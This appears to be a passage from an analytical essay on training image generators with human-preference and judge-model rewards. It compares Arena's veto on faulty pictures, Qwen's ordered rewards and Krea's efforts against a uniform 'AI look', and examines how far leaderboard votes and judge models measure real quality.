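After this first stage of training, the researchers examined 205 cases in which the best version had failed and found two recurring patterns. The generator added unrequested garbled text, such as meaningless strings on a napkin. It also drifted towards photorealism when the prompt named another style. For example, when asked for a picture in the style of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original generator kept to that style, but the trained one made the picture look more like a photograph.

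They built a detector for each pattern, using the same judge model that answers the other questions. The judge can spot garbled text in a single picture. Excessive photorealism is harder to judge from one picture, so the judge compares the new picture with one that the untrained generator made for the same prompt, and sees the pair in both orders. The photorealism detector applies only to prompts that ask for a non-photographic style.

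The detectors work as a veto on the preference reward. Let z be a picture's preference score in standard deviations, and let v be 1 if an applicable detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The program replaces z with

z − v × max(z, 0).

Suppose a strict prompt produces a picture of a mug that scores 2 standard deviations above average on preference, 0.5 above on faithfulness and 0.3 above on the check for additions, for a total of 2.8. If the mug has a line of gibberish on it, v is 1, the preference score becomes 2 − 2 = 0 and the total drops to 0.8. If the same gibberish appears on a picture with a preference score of −1, max(z, 0) is 0 and the preference score stays at −1. The veto cancels a positive preference score but cannot push it below 0, so a flawed picture can still have a positive total, as the mug does.

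Ban and colleagues also tried a simpler design that treats a clean result as a fourth reward, but a generator can earn that reward with any dull picture that contains no text. The generator trained this way won 52.6% of comparisons with the original, compared with 63.5% for the one trained with the veto.

The second stage of training repeats the first with the veto included. For the final version, the researchers averaged the weight changes from the two stages. The versions from the two stages clearly lost to the original 204 and 234 times, but only 92 of these losses were on the same prompts.

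### What the judge models preferred

To evaluate each version, two judge models compared its pictures with those of the untrained FLUX.2 [dev] on 1,000 prompts from the site's users. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, each picture got half a win. Every version in the table except the one trained on faithfulness alone used Ban and colleagues' own preference model.

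| Rewards used in training | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, with additions checked on every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Both, with additions checked on strict prompts (first stage) | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same with the veto (second stage) | 63.5% | 56.7% |
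| Average of the two stages | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Training on five million votes alone produced a generator that one judge rated equal to the original and the other rated worse. During that training, the win rate for faithfulness fell below 50% and kept falling, while the win rate for looks stayed at or above 50%. Training for faithfulness alone did even more harm, washing out detail. The large improvement came from combining the votes with training for faithfulness.

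Training on both preference and faithfulness brings back the problem of unrequested objects, because an extra object can make a requested one easier to recognise. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the version trained this way also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Checking for additions on every prompt removed some of these extra objects, but in another example it reduced a harmless background to flat white.

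The gate's benefit varies a lot. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it added less than 1 point to the win rate in the table, but 11 points when PickScore replaced the preference model. The veto alone brought no overall gain, though the second stage won more often because of clean lettering. Each recipe was trained only once, and Ban and colleagues' margins of error, about 2.5 points, account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs.

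The figures are probably a little too high as well, because each is for the best of five saved versions, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts. On 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2, which were not used to choose the versions, the final version won 60.1%. The first stage won 56.3% on these prompts, barely more than the 55.6% for preference and faithfulness without any check on additions. Ban and colleagues suggest that these prompts are simpler and so leave less for the extra checks to correct.

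Training on preference alone harmed Ideogram 4, the other generator, much more. The trained version won only 26.6% of comparisons with the original when Gemini judged them, and 28.5% when GPT-5.4 did. Ideogram 4 began with the higher leaderboard rating, so this fits the earlier finding in Janus-Pro that a flawed reward can harm a good generator more. The first-stage recipe raised the win rates to 55.3% and 62.3%, respectively. Every Ideogram run also included a reward for correct lettering, because training would otherwise have made the lettering worse.

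The judges' results sometimes conflict. For Ideogram trained on preference and faithfulness, Gemini gave a win rate of 40.1% and GPT-5.4 gave 57.9%. A developer using only one judge would have drawn a firm conclusion, and using the other would have led to the opposite one.

The preference model became more useful as the number of votes grew. With about 10,000 votes, the first-stage recipe won 53.7% of comparisons judged by Gemini. It won 60.7% with 100,000 votes, 61.1% with 500,000, and 64.2% with the full collection. The first tenfold increase added 7 points and the next 56-fold increase only 3.5, which agrees with the steeply diminishing returns in the text experiments. However, the models with fewer votes were earlier checkpoints from the same training run, so they had also had less training.

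### From ratings to win rates

On the leaderboard, FLUX.2 [dev] had a rating of 1132.8. The first-stage version reached 1190.3 and the final version 1202.1, a gain of 69 points. In the Elo system, a generator that leads another by a gap of G points should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−G/400))

of their comparisons. For G = 69, 10^(−0.1725) is 0.67, and 1/1.67 is about 60%. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, where 174 Elo points equal a score gap of 1. If people chose between the old and new FLUX.2 pictures for ten prompts, they would be expected to prefer the new one six times and the old one four times.

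The 60% win rate is a prediction, because each rating comes from votes against many other generators. The ratings have margins of error of 14 and 13 points. If these are independent 95% margins, the true gain is between about 50 and 88 points, which corresponds to win rates from 57% to 62%.

| Generator | Gain in rating | Win rate implied by votes | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
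| FLUX.2, first stage | 57.5 | 58% | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| FLUX.2, final version | 69 | 60% | 66.0% | 57.2% |
| Ideogram 4, first stage | 19.5 | 53% | 55.3% | 62.3% |

Gemini overestimated the gain in all three cases. Its 66.0% for the final FLUX.2 implies a lead of about 115 points, compared with 69 from users' votes. This may be because Gemini models also wrote the training questions and expanded the test prompts. GPT-5.4 slightly underestimated the gain for FLUX.2 but greatly overestimated it for Ideogram. The comparison isn't exact because the researchers had removed very short prompts and prompts in other languages from the judges' test.

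Both judges got the direction of the change right for all three generators, and users' votes confirm that the full recipe made the generators more popular, which is better evidence than most studies of preference training provide. Ban and colleagues didn't enter the preference-only versions in the user vote, though, so only the judge models support the claim that training on votes alone would have made Ideogram so much worse.

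The researchers also work for the company that runs the leaderboard. Voters don't know which generator made a picture, so they can't favour one by name. But the reward model learned from visitors to the same site whose visitors later judged the result, so the new votes aren't a fully independent check. If those visitors share an unusual taste, training will have moved the generators towards it and raised their ratings. The PickScore results are somewhat reassuring, because that model learned from another site's users. With PickScore, the final recipe won 62.6% and 62.3% of the judges' comparisons, about the same on average as with Arena's own votes.

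### Qwen's order of rewards

In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe similar training for a production generator. They order their rewards, starting with the one they consider most basic. The first scores only how well the picture matches the prompt, and a picture with a missing object or the wrong number of objects can't score well even if everything else is right. The second scores light, texture and composition. The third applies to pictures of people and scores natural skin and hair, correct anatomy and facial attractiveness. It gets extra weight when the prompt asks for a portrait.

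The bias that Mannering and colleagues found in reward models is thus a stated aim here. Many people who request a portrait probably want an attractive one, but someone who asks for a tired night-shift nurse may not. The prompt-matching reward would have to outweigh the portrait reward for the image to match that request. Xu, Gao and colleagues didn't test training without the portrait reward, and they report no measure of whether faces became more alike.

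They also compared two ways of training a reward model. In one, annotators chose between two pictures. In the other, they scored each picture from 1 to 5, and the model learned to predict the score. Judging by the examples in the report, generators trained with the score-based model made better-looking pictures with fewer faults. The researchers' explanation is that a score records how good a picture is, while a choice records only which of two is better.

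That is true, but their own training method discards most of the difference because, like Flow-GRPO, it uses only how a picture compares with the others in its group. The instructions to annotators may matter more. Annotators who gave scores rated structure and visible AI artifacts separately from general quality, while those who compared pairs gave priority to how well the picture matched the prompt.

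When the researchers applied the reward to all 40 generation steps, reward hacking degraded the pictures within a few rounds. Training on only some of the steps, mostly early ones, slowed this down because including fewer late steps gave the generator less opportunity to exploit the score through texture.

The other finding is that using classifier-free guidance to generate the training pictures, but not to update the weights, avoided two problems. The generator collapsed when guidance was used in both steps. When it was used in neither, the reward rose steadily, but the generator forgot particular styles and the faces of celebrities.

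In blind votes, training raised the generator's rating from 1115 to 1193 for text-to-image and from 1256 to 1349 for editing. By the Elo formula, the new version should beat the old in 61% of text-to-image comparisons and 63% of editing comparisons. The text-to-image rating rose in all eight categories, including by 91 points for photorealism. These gains are larger than Ban and colleagues achieved, but attractive faces alone can change a rating, as Mannering and colleagues illustrated by replaying their participants' choices. The votes don't separate the effect of better-looking people from that of better pictures in the 78-point text-to-image gain.

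### The "AI look"

A generator can gain votes while its pictures become recognisably artificial. In July 2025, Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, and Krea, which makes image-generation tools, released a generator meant to avoid this. Krea described the problem as pictures with waxy skin, bright light and heavily blurred backgrounds, in an account that the blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes at length.

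Krea gives several causes for the look. Developers had concentrated on measurable skills, such as rendering text or filling a wine glass to the brim, and had neglected style. Many also used the same program, LAION Aesthetics, to select attractive training pictures, and Krea found it strongly biased towards women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and brightness. In *The Algorithmic Gaze*, a study of that program, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) object to using it as a universal measure because judgements of beauty depend on personal taste and culture. If Krea is right about the program's bias, generators acquire part of the look before any preference training begins.

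The remaining cause is that training averages different people's tastes. Krea argues that if one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a generator trained on both people's choices will satisfy neither.

Whether this happens depends on how much people like the compromise. Suppose half of users value a fashion photograph at 3 and a drawing at 0 on the Bradley-Terry scale, the other half have the opposite taste, and everyone values a glossy picture between the two styles at 2. Against the photograph, the glossy picture wins 27% of votes from the first half and 88% from the second, or 57.5% overall, and by symmetry it does equally well against the drawing. A reward model fitted to these votes ranks the glossy picture first, although it is nobody's favourite. If everyone valued it at 1 instead, it would win about 42% of votes against either style, and the training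 would not favour it.

In the first case, the compromise is reasonable if everyone must get the same kind of picture. It gives users an average of 2, while a generator that makes only fashion photographs gives half of them 3 and the rest nothing, an average of 1.5. But if users can choose between a generator for photographs and one for drawings, everyone gets 3. Krea's remedy, an "opinionated" model with a definite style, makes most sense for people who know what they want and can choose a tool to match. Someone who has only one generator on their phone may be better off with the compromise.

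Krea's team applied the remedy by using a small, carefully chosen collection. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the team found that fewer than a million selected pictures worked better than larger mixed collections, and that public preference datasets often brought in symmetry, soft textures and bland composition. These are the team's own observations, not results from a controlled experiment, so they don't separate the effect of averaging tastes from the effect of choosing better pictures.

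The evidence for the result is also thin. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* announcement claims that people preferred the model to earlier open generators and rated it level with the company's own closed model FLUX1.1 [pro], but gives no figures. The blog post compares three of the model's pictures with OpenAI's. Its writer found OpenAI's picture of a cat on a cabinet closer to the prompt but liked the Krea version much better. One person's view of three pictures, with the names visible, proves little, but it is a clear example of someone preferring the less faithful picture.

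### Preventing a house style

Krea's next generator kept the same aim and added more safeguards. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, June 2026) describes four rewards, for general aesthetics, match with the prompt, lettering and structural faults. The last was needed because training on aesthetics and prompt-matching alone produced pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. Krea's team found that general judge models often missed these faults, independently identifying the weakness that the Janus-Pro researchers measured with their pairs of clean and faulty pictures.

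Krea's own staff provided the human part of its preference data. Because they know the model's faults, they can recognise a recurring fault that an outside rater would see only once. Their choices also reflect one company's taste, which an opinionated model needs but which makes the data a poor sample of users in general.

Krea 2 includes a language model that expands short prompts into detailed ones, and Lee and colleagues trained it on the quality of the resulting pictures. Such a model can learn a single safe style and write it into every prompt, which makes the pictures look alike even if the image generator is unchanged. They therefore added a reward for visual differences between the pictures in a group. When they reduced its weight during training, variety collapsed again, so they kept the reward active to the end.

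### What a vote at first sight leaves out

Leaderboard voters judge pictures made from their own prompts, but they have also chosen to spend time comparing generators. Some may be testing a difficult prompt out of curiosity and have no use for the picture. Their votes are a good guide to what they like but a weaker guide to what a catalogue designer or a teacher needs.

Users also vote within moments of seeing the pictures, so the vote doesn't record whether they later noticed a sixth finger, spent twenty minutes removing an object, or never used the picture. A designer might vote for the more striking of two pictures and then find that the plainer one fits her page. A rating combines thousands of these first impressions, and collecting more votes won't add information about what happened afterwards.

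Votes on single pictures also don't reveal repetition. If training gives every portrait the same pleasant face, and that face wins 60% of votes, the model's rating rises by about 70 points. But someone illustrating a book with twelve characters would soon notice that they all look alike. A leaderboard could ask some voters to compare sets of pictures, as Chen, Hu and colleagues did with their raters.

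Ratings are also relative, like a reward model's scores, so a generator's expected win rate can fall when stronger competitors join, even if its images stay the same.

A test of use over time would randomly assign people to the old or the new version of a generator for a month, without telling them which they had. The developer could compare how many pictures each group kept, how often they repeated a request, how much they edited the results and how many people returned. Neither Ban and colleagues nor Xu, Gao and colleagues report such a test. The results would still need careful interpretation, because a user who makes forty pictures in an evening may be delighted or may be failing to get the one she wants. Asking her at the end whether she got it would show which.
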